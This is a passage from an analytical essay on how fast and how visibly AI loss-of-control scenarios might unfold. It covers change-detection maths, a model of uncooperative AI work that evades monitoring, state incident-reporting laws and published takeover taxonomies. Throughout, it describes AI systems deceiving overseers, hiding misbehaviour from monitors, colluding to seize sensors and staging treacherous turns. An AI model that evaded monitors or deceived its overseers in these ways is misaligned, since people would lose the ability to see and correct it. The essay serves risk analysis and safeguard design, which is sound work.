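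If the readings follow a bell curve and the change shifts their average by *d* standard deviations, *D* is *d*²/2. A reading *z* standard deviations above the old average gets a score of *dz* − *d*²/2. After the change, *z* averages *d*, so the score averages *d*² − *d*²/2, or *d*²/2. Halving the shift cuts *D* to a quarter, so the change takes about four times as long to find.

Suppose the agency accepts one false alarm every 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years. Since ln(1,000) is about 6.9, the delays are:

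- for a clear shift, *d* = 1: 6.9 / 0.5 ≈ 14 weeks
- for a faint shift, *d* = 0.2: 6.9 / 0.02 ≈ 345 weeks

Both figures are rough, and the formula overstates the delay most for faint shifts. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) analyses finer approximations, which give about 10 and 111 weeks. It also proves that an adversary who knows how often the detector may raise false alarms can make a change so faint that detecting it takes about as long as the gap between false alarms.

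A ten-week delay is enough to change the outcome in one of the four cases, because it would cut the warning of the fast, visible danger from nine months to about six and a half, less than the seven months people need. A delay of 111 weeks would still leave people more than five years to deal with the slow, visible danger, but the alarm for the slow, hidden danger would come more than a year and a half after the point of no return. Subtracting the delay from the warning time is crude, because a real monitor would start collecting evidence before the danger reached the alarm level.

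The agency could shorten the delay by accepting more false alarms. If it accepted one a year instead of one every 19 years, the delay for the faint shift would fall from 111 weeks to about 24, according to the finer approximations. But each false alarm might lead to a needless shutdown, and officials afraid of looking foolish, like the students in the smoke-filled room, would probably prefer the less sensitive setting.

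*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of this trade-off. It simulates a shift of 0.1 standard deviations after the 500th reading, which is too small to see on a graph. CUSUM found the shift 60 readings later. A threshold half as high would have found it sooner, but would also have raised a false alarm at reading 112. The 60-reading delay was lucky, since the finer approximations suggest an average of up to about 230 readings for the higher threshold.

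More frequent readings would also shorten the delay. If daily readings were each as informative as weekly ones, the delay would be one-seventh as long. This holds only if the readings are independent, and seven reports from copies of the same AI model might not be.

### When visibility falls as the danger grows

The simple formula assumes that *v* stays the same throughout the onset. But *v* could change if an AI gets better at hiding, or if people hand over more of the monitoring to AI systems that share its faults.

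Suppose *v* starts at 0.8 and falls steadily to zero as *x* rises to 1. Observers then see 0.8 × (1 − *x*) × *x*. This peaks at 0.2 when *x* is 0.5, which is just enough to set off the alarm. If *v* had started at 0.79, the alarm would never have gone off, and during the second half of the onset the problem would have seemed to be going away.

Fading signals cause similar trouble when the data are noisy. Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021), in *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*, show that the detection delay depends on how quickly information accumulates after the change. If the signal grows, as it does early in a new wave of a pandemic, information accumulates at an increasing rate. If the signal fades slowly enough, a detector can still find the change. But their guarantee fails if the information in each reading shrinks in inverse proportion to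 the number of readings since the change, so that the hundredth reading is a hundredth as informative as the first.

### EleutherAI's model

In August 2026 the research group EleutherAI published a model in which visibility and danger affect each other. The model divides the work AI does to build new AI systems into two pools. Cooperative work helps people oversee and correct future systems. Uncooperative work makes future systems harder to oversee and tends to make them do the same to their successors. People also do some of the work, but their share shrinks as AI does more.

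Cooperative work sometimes produces uncooperative systems by accident, which EleutherAI calls leakage. Uncooperative systems also produce more systems like themselves. People and cooperative AI build monitoring tools and fix some of the problems they find. Meanwhile AI gets harder to monitor, partly because it becomes more complex and partly because uncooperative systems work to avoid detection.

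The share of uncooperative behaviour that people can see is *m*/(*m* + *e*), where *m* is the stock of monitoring and *e* is the stock of things that defeat it. If *m* and *e* are equal, people see half of the uncooperative behaviour. This share corresponds to *v* in the simple formula, except that it can change.

EleutherAI starts with developers observing misbehaviour in about 2.5% of tasks. It assumes that they see half of the misbehaviour, so the true figure is 5%. With its central settings, the uncooperative share of AI work rises to about 25% and stays there. EleutherAI treats any share above 10% as high risk, though it calls this threshold somewhat arbitrary.

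Monitoring about three times as much would keep the share below 10%, as would halving leakage or fixing known problems six times faster. But even extremely fast repairs would leave the share at about 8%, because people can't fix problems they haven't seen.

#### Smooth failures that take months

No single event in the model marks the loss of control, but the change can be quick. EleutherAI measures time by the growth of AI work, and converts this to calendar time by assuming AI work doubles every five months. At that rate, AI would contribute as much as people after about a year, a point EleutherAI calls parity.

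On the central path, the uncooperative share passes 10% about 1.4 years after parity and reaches 20% after more than five years. EleutherAI also ran the model many times with different settings, and most of the failures were faster. Of the runs that ended above 20%, half passed 20% within about 1.4 years of parity and a quarter within about five months.

In this model, faster AI progress speeds up leakage, monitoring and evasion equally, so events go through the same stages in less time. If AI work doubled every three months instead of every five, what took 1.4 years would take about ten months. In the simple formula too, speed changes how long the warning lasts but not the share of the onset it covers.

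This holds only for processes that speed up along with AI. A parliament that takes seven months to pass a law would still take seven months, so it would have less time to spare.

#### Weakened warning signs

In most runs, observed misbehaviour rises when actual misbehaviour does. Uncooperative AI weakens this signal but seldom erases it. AI systems are already hard to monitor, so a little extra evasion makes only a small difference at first. An uncooperative system also has to operate for some time before it can develop new ways to hide.

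Overall, 35% of the simulated futures end well, meaning that the uncooperative share ends below 10%. The proportion is 60% among futures where observed misbehaviour is no higher than today's when AI reaches parity, doing as much work as people, and 29% among the rest. The same test predicts the outcome better once AI does five times as much work as people, with proportions of 79% and 22%, but by then people have less time to act on the result.

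A low rate of observed misbehaviour still can't prove that things are going well. Every simulated path that ends well has a counterpart that ends badly, and their rates of observed misbehaviour stay within two percentage points of each other indefinitely. Two points is a large gap when the starting rate is only 2.5%, so very precise measurements might separate some of these pairs. Signs that things are going badly are more reliable, since by parity about a third of all simulated paths already differ from every good path by more than one percentage point.

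EleutherAI also compared two paths that both end in near-total takeover. On one, based on *AI 2027*, leakage jumps suddenly and observed misbehaviour rises sharply before the AI learns to hide it. On the other, the uncooperative share grows smoothly from almost 40% today, and people see no obvious sign of the takeover because their monitoring catches only about 7% of the misbehaviour. EleutherAI considers 7% unrealistically low, but the comparison still shows how a sudden change can be easier to see than a gradual one.

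People can estimate how much they were missing by testing old models with new tools. EleutherAI looked at charts in Anthropic's model reports and found that the same model tended to get worse scores on newer audits. This suggests the older audits missed some misbehaviour. But Anthropic had also changed the AI models that judged the results, and the new judges may have been stricter.

#### Weaknesses of the model

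EleutherAI presents the model as a proof of concept, not a working early warning system, and acknowledges that its inputs are uncertain. The true uncooperative share today could be anywhere from 1% to 67%. The model also treats all misbehaviour as if it could spread to future systems, although most of today's misbehaviour can't spread effectively. If only a tenth of it could, the uncooperative share would end up at about 1.5% instead of 25%.

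The failures are smooth partly because EleutherAI kept the rates of leakage and self-propagation constant. A sudden jump in leakage would cause an abrupt failure. When EleutherAI let these rates fluctuate, the share of futures that ended well fell from 35% to between 20% and 29%.

The model leaves out changes in policy, so people in it never respond to a bad trend by spending more on safety. It also assumes that they never "correct" harmless AI work, so it has no false alarms and can't show the drawbacks of a more sensitive alarm.

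EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?* responds to the worry that deceptive AI would make this kind of model useless. It argues that deception distorts measurements of misbehaviour first, and that the underlying rates of leakage and self-propagation are much harder to disrupt. This argument is reasonable for AI that misbehaves often but helps less with a treacherous turn, because an AI that did its job properly for eighteen months before attacking would hardly show up in a count of uncooperative tasks.

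### When reporting deadlines start

Some new laws require AI developers to report serious incidents within days. These deadlines start when a developer learns about an incident, which may be long after it happened.

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, gives developers of the most powerful AI models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, according to the law's text as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours, but this deadline also depends on discovery.

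New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline. In a memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), Governor Kathy Hochul described the 72 hours as starting when someone has determined that an incident occurred. Under that rule, a developer could have put off the deadline by continuing to investigate.

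Under the amended law, in the New York State Senate's *Reporting*, the 72 hours also start when a developer learns enough facts to establish a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. A developer can no longer wait until it is certain, but neither state's deadline starts while the only evidence is in a log that nobody has read.

Suppose a reportable incident went unnoticed for 72 days, as the false tip in Philadelphia did. The developer would have to report it by day 87 in California and by day 75 in New York. Better monitoring could shorten the delay by up to 72 days, compared with 12 days for New York's shorter deadline.

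The false tip itself would probably not have counted as a critical safety incident. The New York State Senate's *Definitions* lists four kinds of incident, and California's law has the same four. Three require actual harm, such as a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. It could apply to an AI still preparing a treacherous turn, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

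Both laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In the one-year handover, nobody gets hurt and no single incident stands out, so society could lose control of its decisions without anything triggering a reporting deadline.

The public may find out about a reported incident much later than the government does. Both states exempt incident reports from their public records laws. Instead, they will publish anonymised summaries once a year, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York.

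Both laws impose one duty that doesn't depend on a discovery. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, normally every three months. The summaries could alert officials to a growing danger before anyone would call it an incident. But a summary can include only what the developer has looked for and found, and the developer has to look only for the kinds of catastrophe that the law defines.

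## How published taxonomies mix the two properties

Most published schemes for classifying AI catastrophes use a term about time, such as "fast", "gradual" or "abrupt", but these terms refer to different things in different schemes. The schemes usually mention visibility only in passing.

Bostrom defines bangs and whimpers by both pace and outcome, but not by visibility. A bang is a sudden extinction, and a whimper is a gradual change that leaves a civilisation without what we value. Critch's slow war fits neither category because it kills everyone, but not suddenly.

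### What the time labels measure

A 2021 classification compares seven well-known stories of AI takeover:

- In the brain-in-a-box story, one AI quickly becomes superintelligent in a world much like today's. Bostrom's takeover scenario is the usual example.
- The flash economy is Critch's story of automated organisations that come to dominate trade within months.
- Production Web is Critch's slower version, in which companies automate themselves over several years.
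- The whimper is the first half of Christiano's *What failure looks like*, where institutions meet their targets while people lose influence.
- The bang is the second half of the same essay, where influence-seeking AI systems spread and then fail together.
- The colluding-factory story, also by Christiano, begins like the whimper, but the AI systems eventually seize the sensors that people use to check on them.
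- In Kokotajlo's runaway-leader story, AI progress is fast but has no sudden jump. One AI buys more computers, improves itself and pulls ahead until it can defeat everyone else.

Three variables are enough to tell these stories apart: speed, the number of AI systems that take over, and how the systems' goals went wrong. Speed means whether AI capabilities jump within a very short period, much faster than past progress would suggest. The brain in a box and the flash economy count as fast, and the other five count as slow.

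This is sensible to measure, but it differs from both the length of the onset and the length of the final act. Christiano called the second half of his essay a "bang" because it ends in a rapid cascade of failures. The classification labels the same story "slow" because the AI systems improve gradually beforehand. Both labels are accurate, but they describe different parts of the story.

A follow-up to the classification redefines slow scenarios as those in which people lose control over a period of years, but still defines fast scenarios as those in which AI gains capabilities quickly. The two words now refer to the speed of different processes, so a scenario in which capabilities jumped in a month and people then took ten years to hand over control would be both fast and slow.

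Another approach compares the speed of events with people's ability to keep up. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, explores how harms such as disinformation, cyberattacks and unemployment could worsen one another until they add up to a catastrophe. Bales assumes a "human-comprehensible pace of change", in which events move slowly enough for people to engage with them, if only by using AI tools and building more agile institutions. Bales sets aside the possibility of radical change over weeks, days or hours.

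This comes close to comparing the onset with the response time, the comparison that matters for survival. But under this definition, the same calendar pace could be slow for a government that can pass an emergency law in a week and fast for one that needs seven months. The word "comprehensible" also brings in visibility, because people can't engage with a change they haven't noticed.

Some schemes use time words to describe the shape of a change. *Signals in the Noise* describes loss of control as varying in severity and "temporality". Under temporality, it contrasts a single event with a build-up through drift and dependency, and either could be quick. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, scenarios vary in how severe and widespread their effects are and in "how quickly they manifest". "Manifest" can mean "happen" or "become apparent", and in a treacherous turn the two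 could be years apart.

In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) chose severity and persistence as their axes. Persistence is how hard the harm is to interrupt once it has begun, so it involves time but leaves out everything that happens before the harm. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which 12 were concrete enough to place on a graph. They estimated the economic cost of each of the 12 and used the same figure for both axes. The graph therefore has only one dimension in practice, although they accept that severity and persistence won't always match.

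Measuring a catastrophe by its economic effects also works poorly when it starts by making people richer. The flash economy would register as a huge gain for most of its first year. Stix and colleagues didn't have to address this problem because they excluded human disempowerment from their scope, citing its "uncertain nature".

Time words can also appear in the names of categories without any measurement behind them. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes six risks, including "sudden loss of control" and "gradual loss of control", using seven dimensions:

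- whether someone intends the harm
- whether the AI causes it by succeeding or by failing
- whether it comes from people, from AI or from both
- whether one agent causes it or several do
- whether the path to harm is linear or runs through feedback loops
- whether it reaches people outside the activity
- whether it is a direct effect or a knock-on effect

Chin's seven dimensions include neither speed nor visibility. In Chin's summary, the sudden and gradual categories differ on four of the seven. Most clearly, sudden loss of control involves a single agent and a linear path, while gradual loss of control involves several agents and feedback loops. The categories are therefore named for their timing but distinguished mostly by their causes. Chin didn't adopt velocity as a dimension, despite noting that the European Union's code of practice considers whether a risk has "high velocity".

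### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive and accumulative risk is also mainly about causes. According to the decisive hypothesis in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the danger from superintelligence is an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. In this scenario, the harm starts with one AI and spreads through interdependent systems such as markets, supply chains and energy grids. Nothing counteracts it strongly enough, because each resource the AI gains makes the next one easier to get.

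Under the accumulative hypothesis, many AI systems cause smaller problems in different places. These problems interact and make society less able to absorb a shock. Eventually an event triggers a collapse from which people can't recover, though they might have coped with the same event a few years earlier.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a thought experiment called the Perfect Storm, set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made sensible public debate almost impossible. Criminals hack into home systems through smart fridges and mirrors, and surveillance is so widespread that people censor themselves.

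Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts bring down financial markets that were already unstable. People riot, and years of disinformation make it hard to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks start to fail too. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Kasirzadeh had good reasons, mostly unrelated to speed, for distinguishing decisive from accumulative risk. Researchers who worry about extinction and researchers who worry about surveillance, discrimination or misinformation have often treated their subjects as separate. If smaller harms can add up to an existential catastrophe, work on those harms also reduces existential risk. The two hypotheses also call for different institutions. Kasirzadeh suggests managing decisive risk with central controls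 like those that limit the spread of nuclear weapons, and accumulative risk with a network of bodies that watch different sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole system.

One objection is that nobody could track so many interacting problems. Kasirzadeh replies that this complexity is a reason to build better monitoring, with agreed thresholds and early warning signals. The reply is fair, but it doesn't show that such monitoring would work.

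The hypotheses include few claims about time. Kasirzadeh draws both paths on a graph whose time axis has no units, and explains that the graph shows differences in kind and doesn't predict timing. An accumulative catastrophe builds up gradually, but it also ends quickly, because the collapse follows a trigger.

Kasirzadeh introduces visibility in the wording of the summary. It describes the decisive path as an "overt" takeover and compares the accumulative path to a boiling frog, which supposedly doesn't notice its water getting hotter. Neither idea is part of the formal hypotheses. The treacherous turn is abrupt but covert for most of its length. In the Perfect Storm, hardly anyone could fail to notice the loss of 40% of the world's jobs. In the terms used earlier, people would detect the problems but might not recognise how unemployment, propaganda and cyberattacks were combining to make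 a collapse possible.

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh makes invisibility more central. Her main example of accumulative risk is a financial crisis. For decades, banks kept less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from the others, so shortages didn't lead to stricter rules. The system's loss of resilience was "neither noticed nor corrected" until a shock exposed it.

This plausibly explains why warnings fail, because a system that absorbs every small shock gives people little reason to worry. But the accumulative hypothesis doesn't require the buildup to go unnoticed. Regulators could watch reserves fall every year and let the decline continue because lending was profitable. Vredenburgh also points out that a decisive risk can build up from many small choices. Each slightly more capable AI adds only a little danger, so no single decision to develop one looks reckless.

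### How visibility gets in

The 2021 classification has no variable for visibility, but it partly ranks scenarios by visibility through several comparisons of how much warning people would get. Cruder measures leave more small accidents for people to notice, so such accidents should be more common in the colluding-factory story than in the whimper, and more common still in Production Web, where companies train AI simply to produce as much as possible.

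The follow-up goes further, but oddly puts visibility under the heading of competitive pressure. That heading covers all its reasons why people might keep using dangerous AI. Some are commercial or military. Others are that life really is getting better on every measure people check, that the AI systems hide their faults, or that the faults take years to show. These other reasons don't require competition, because a company that can't see a danger may keep using the AI without any pressure to do so.

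Slow stories in particular attract this kind of explanation because people in them have years to act, and the writer has to explain why they didn't. In a fast story, speed is enough to explain why nobody stopped the AI. The writer of a slow story can say that people couldn't tell what was happening, or that they could tell but carried on because stopping would have meant giving up too much. Readers who remember only the first explanation will think of slow dangers as hidden.

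For IST, gradualness is a source of hope because it leaves time for early detection, but in the boiling-frog comparison it is the reason people get no warning. Stix and colleagues call loss of control a potentially "creeping problem" because it may be hard to identify the moment when people lost control, especially in advance. This is a claim about visibility, which neither of their axes covers.

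The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers visibility in two separate places. For AI that actively undermines control, it lists abilities such as deception and evading oversight. For the wider erosion of human autonomy, it describes a gap in the evidence, because researchers lack methods to detect or measure the combined effect of many small losses. A reader would have to put these passages together to compare how easily people could see the two dangers.

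*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger et al.) comes closest to a real scale of visibility. It lists 12 traces that an AI outside human control might leave, and rates how feasible each is to observe and how useful it would be. It treats visibility as dependent on the observer. For example, it rates the feasibility of observing an AI copy itself across computer networks as low for outsiders but high for someone with a regulator's access.

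The ratings by Bollinger and colleagues also conflict with the boiling frog idea that gradual change goes unnoticed. They rate budgets, purchasing records and regulatory filings, which can show an institution drifting into dependence on AI, as highly feasible to observe. If these ratings are right, an outsider could spot slow institutional drift more easily than an escaped AI. The ratings draw on 14 expert interviews and a review of published work, and nobody has checked them against a confirmed case. They apply to individual traces, so a scenario that leaves several traces has no overall score.

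### The scenarios recoded

The table sorts the seven takeover stories, Kasirzadeh's two types and gradual disempowerment by speed and visibility, as defined earlier. The decisive stretch is the part of a story in which most control changes hands, whether or not anyone sees it. The observer is the general public. Entries marked with an asterisk are judgements, and the others follow the published descriptions.

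| Scenario | Length of onset | Decisive stretch | Visibility before the point of no return | Original label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | Not stated; could be days or years* | Short | Low if the AI hides its aims* | Fast |
| Flash economy | About a year at most* | Months* | People see the benefits but not the loss of control* | Fast |
| Whimper | Years, with no clear end | None | Some people recognise the danger | Slow |
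| Colluding factory | Years | Short: a sudden seizure | People see small accidents but misjudge the cause* | Slow |
| Production Web | Several years | Not stated | High: obvious signs of losing control | Slow |
| Bang | Years | Short: a rapid cascade | People see worsening disasters but may not know which other systems are dangerous* | Slow |
| Runaway leader | Not stated; probably years* | Short* | People see the AI's lead but not its plan* | Slow |
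| Decisive risk | Not stated | Short: an abrupt event | Not stated for the preparation; the takeover is "overt" | Decisive |
| Accumulative risk (Perfect Storm) | More than ten years* | Short: a triggered collapse | People see the separate harms but not how they combine* | Accumulative |
| Gradual disempowerment | No fixed length | None* | Mixed: growth hides it for a while, and people who see it may fail to stop it | Gradual |

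Every label except "gradual" covers at least one scenario with a short decisive stretch, so readers can infer very little from the label about whether people would face a sudden crisis at the end.

Six of the ten entries for visibility are judgements, compared with four for onset length. The stories contain more dates than descriptions of who could have known what. Some of the judgements could easily change. In the runaway-leader story, for example, a rival company might notice the unusual purchases of computers long before the public does. Brain in a box is the hardest to code, because the length of its onset depends on when the AI first hides something, and most versions don't include that moment.

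The entries for the bang also show why one word is often not enough to describe visibility. In the follow-up's reading, people see an escalating series of disasters and respond badly. Some of these disasters are likely to involve AI systems violently seeking power, so people can see what kind of danger they face. But they may not know which of the systems that seem to be working well would also turn on them.

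### Four kinds of mislabelling

Published taxonomies often classify hidden scenarios as fast. Chin uses the 1973 coup in Chile as a historical precedent for sudden loss of control. The armed forces overthrew President Salvador Allende six months after his coalition had increased its share of the vote from 36% in 1970 to 44%. Chin describes the coup as covertly coordinated, and adds that an AI takeover would be harder to prevent if it gave few detectable signs.

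So the coup succeeds in large part because it is secret, even though the example is supposed to illustrate suddenness. If the government had known about the plan in time, it could have chosen how to respond, perhaps by arresting the officers, though it might still have lost. A planner who classifies the coup as "sudden" may invest in responding faster on the day and overlook the value of discovering the plot sooner.

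The opposite mistake is to classify a quiet change as slow. On Chin's dimensions, the flash economy matches gradual loss of control much better than sudden loss of control, because it involves many AI systems, none of which needs to intend the outcome, and it runs on feedback loops. Yet people probably lose control within about a year. A regulator who took "gradual" literally might plan a five-year study. The 2021 classification avoids this error because it is based on whether capabilities jump, as they do in the flash economy.

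People may also assume that a danger went unnoticed when others saw it and put up with it. Production Web develops over several years with obvious signs that people are losing control, and strong incentives keep it going. In Chin's sketch of gradual disempowerment, AI takes over people's jobs until they can't afford to meet their basic needs, and the unemployed will know that this is happening. Calling that scenario a boiling frog would suggest that society needs better ways to detect the danger, when many of the people affected already know about it and can't escape.

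Ignorance and tolerance can still occur together. Bollinger and colleagues found that when AI agents prove useful, their operators review their work less carefully and lose track of what they have done. Over time, the operators hand over authority they never meant to give. A manager may have approved each step without knowing how much authority the agents had gained overall. Better records would help that manager, but not a company that knows how dependent it is on the agents and fears its competitors more than that dependence.

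The last error is to classify a scenario with several phases by its final phase. "Bang" describes the cascade at the end of Christiano's story but leaves out the years in which AI systems took over much of the economy. "Decisive" likewise describes only the end of a treacherous turn. Writers can also make the reverse mistake and classify a scenario by its build-up. Chin cites the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010 as a precedent for gradual loss of control. American share prices collapsed and recovered in less than half an hour, briefly erasing almost $1 trillion in market value. Chin explains that the crash took minutes but the switch to automated trading took years. That justifies calling the build-up gradual, but classifying the whole event by its build-up would also make the Chilean coup gradual if its planning took long enough.

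This choice can change the apparent balance of expert opinion. In one survey, AI safety and governance researchers estimated how likely different scenarios were, assuming that AI had caused an existential catastrophe. On average, they gave 16% each to the brain in a box and the bang, and 18% to the whimper. They split the rest among war, misuse and other scenarios.

| How someone sorts the three scenarios | Fast or sudden | Slow or gradual |
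|---|---|---|
| By whether AI capabilities jump | 16% | 34% |
| By how the story ends | 32% | 18% |

The two rows differ only in how the bang is treated, so someone could cite the same answers to show that researchers mostly expect a slow catastrophe or mostly expect a sudden one.

### Which labels survive

The 2021 labels still work if readers take them to describe the growth of AI capabilities. They are a poor guide to how much warning people would get, but nobody offered them as one. The follow-up separates noticing an AI's misbehaviour from correcting it, and concentrates on correction. The classification also lists how a takeover becomes irreversible as a variable, so someone could add the point of no return without changing the rest.

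"Accumulative" works well as a label for causes. A planner deciding whether to watch one powerful AI or many interacting systems can use Kasirzadeh's distinction as it stands. "Decisive" works too, as long as nobody takes it to mean that the whole process is visible. Removing "overt" from the summary would not weaken the argument, because the contrast depends on how the damage starts and spreads.

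Chin's two categories are sound, but the names "sudden" and "gradual" are misleading. "Single-agent" and "multi-agent" loss of control would describe them better. Chin uses seven dimensions to match each risk with measures for managing it, such as mapping how AI agents interact when several are involved. Chin acknowledges that the dimensions are subjective and that other useful ones may be missing.

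Several schemes avoid the problem because they don't sort by time. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* bases its taxonomy on whether regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* distinguishes passively ceding control from AI actively undermining it. Both distinctions apply at any speed. However, "passively" could describe people who don't know they are giving up control or people who have voted to give it up.

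"Gradual disempowerment" is the hardest label to judge, because a process can fit Kulveit and colleagues' description and still finish within a few years. The name is now too familiar to replace, so anyone who uses it to plan a response would also have to say how long they expect the process to take and who they expect to notice it.

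## Should visibility be a separate axis?

Anyone who wants to repair these taxonomies has to decide what to do about visibility. It could become an axis, a property by which the taxonomy sorts every scenario, or it could stay as a comment next to labels like "sudden" and "gradual". The case for an axis rests on four premises:

- Speed and visibility can vary independently.
- Plausible scenarios exist for every combination of fast or slow with visible or hidden.
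- Speed and visibility call for different safeguards.
- People who rate the same scenario mostly agree on how visible it is.

If speed and visibility called for the same safeguards, a separate visibility axis could be accurate without changing what anyone did. Planners also couldn't rely on the axis if raters disagreed too much.

### Can the two properties vary independently?

Speed and visibility can vary independently in hypothetical cases. Suppose a test in 2032 reveals the AI's goals to the developer in the ten-year plot. The plot becomes visible to the developer, but it is still a ten-year plot unless someone acts on the result. Or suppose two countries publish equally good monthly statistics on the share of decisions AI makes, and one hands over its decisions in a year while the other takes ten. People in both countries can see the current share equally well, but the speeds differ tenfold.

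Visibility can be a separate axis from speed only under some definitions. Suppose an auditor has a 5% chance of recognising a plot in any given month. The auditor then has a 99.8% chance of recognising a ten-year plot before it ends, but only a 46% chance of recognising a one-year plot. If visibility means the chance of recognising a plot in time, slow plots are more visible simply because they last longer. The monthly chance doesn't depend on the plot's length, so a visibility axis should record what an observer can tell at a given time.

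Companies that investigate computer break-ins measure how fast intruders spread and, separately, how long they go unnoticed. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that criminals took an average of 29 minutes in 2025 to get from the first machine they entered to others on the network. The fastest took 27 seconds. CrowdStrike calls the average a 65% increase in speed, which implies about 48 minutes in 2024. Meanwhile, the median time intruders went unnoticed rose from 11 days to 14, according to *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary of investigations by Google's security firm Mandiant.

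So intruders spread faster and stayed hidden longer in the same year, which would be odd if both measures tracked the same thing. But the two companies investigated different break-ins, and Mandiant (2026) attributes the longer stays to a subset of intruders, so no single group need have become both faster and stealthier. Spies, for example, had a median stay of 122 days. Criminals moved faster, and Kutscher reports that the median time for one criminal group to pass its access to another fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

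The length of an undetected stay also depends on more than visibility. The stay ends when somebody notices the intruder, which may happen because the intruder demands a ransom. It resembles the wait before the alarm in the warning-time formula, which depends on both speed and visibility.

### Do plausible scenarios fill all four combinations?

Published stories cover all four combinations of speed and visibility, from the flash war to the whimper, but they aren't equally believable. The early months of the flash economy are easier to believe than its later building boom, and Production Web requires competition strong enough to stop people from acting on what they see. Nobody can check any of these stories against a real AI catastrophe.

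Filling every cell is also a weak test of whether visibility should be a separate axis. Someone could easily write a story for each combination of speed and location, with the AI's computers in either Europe or America, but nobody would learn much from sorting the stories that way.

A more serious problem is that few scenarios are simply visible or hidden. When the ten scenarios were recoded by speed and visibility, only two got a plain "low" or "high" for visibility. In most of the others, people see something important but misunderstand it. An axis with two positions would force raters to decide whether a misunderstood danger counts as visible.

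### Slowing down and looking harder

Anthropic's recent decisions show how differently the two kinds of safeguard work. In November 2026 its chief executive published a plan for slowing AI development, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) from theft and to improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

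Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives a much smaller estimate of the effect on dangerous capabilities, using a model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In the median forecast, the delay postpones these capabilities by only two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the six weeks. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The postponement is probably so short mainly because Anthropic's other research continues while pretraining waits.

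Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to research more capable ones. If the company kept doing this as AI took over AI research, the forecasters expect it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei wants a law that starts with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which the forecasters expect would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five. All these figures are very uncertain, but it makes sense that a short wait could achieve more than a longer one-time delay, because it applies again to every new model.

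A single delay postpones the start of a catastrophe without lengthening its onset. If the fast, visible danger described earlier began three days late, people would still get nine months' warning. The delay helps only if someone uses the extra time well, as Anthropic says it is doing with security. A wait between models lengthens the onset, so people have longer to respond after the alarm.

Some people want to slow AI development far more. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project to delay superintelligence until 2040. Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In this comparison, Amodei's plan only slows the car to about 85 km/h, when the driver should stop.

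The fog illustrates why both speed and visibility matter. A driver who can see 50 metres ahead reaches anything that comes into view in two seconds at 90 km/h, and in about 2.1 seconds at 85 km/h. Seeing 100 metres ahead would double both times. In Häggström's version the driver can barely see a hand held out in front, so even 10 km/h would be too fast.

#### What outside evaluators add

Other parts of Amodei's plan are more about improving visibility. Companies would have to assess the risks of each new model, and government agencies or licensed outsiders would test it. Companies would also have to give independent evaluators roughly the access that an employee has. Amodei wants such evaluators because, although Anthropic's own reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years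 to Understand His Models*).

The two imaginary cases show how much the choice of safeguard can matter. A six-week delay would make little difference to the ten-year plot, since six weeks is only about 1% of that time. An evaluator who could recognise the AI's hidden goal would have up to ten years to find it. In the one-year handover, the same evaluator might find every AI doing exactly what its owner wanted. The statistics that Kulveit and colleagues want would be more useful there, as would rules that slowed institutions' adoption of AI so that people had time to read the statistics.

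Speed measures and visibility measures can also support each other. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, gives "strengthen oversight" as one reason the world may need to buy time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September essay that came before the November plan, Amodei (2026) similarly argues that slower progress would give risk prevention time to keep up.

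Visibility measures can help people check speed measures in turn. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one commenter asks how anyone could tell whether the pause is real. Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another expects an employee would expose a fake pause. An outside evaluator with access to the company's computing records could settle the question without a whistleblower.

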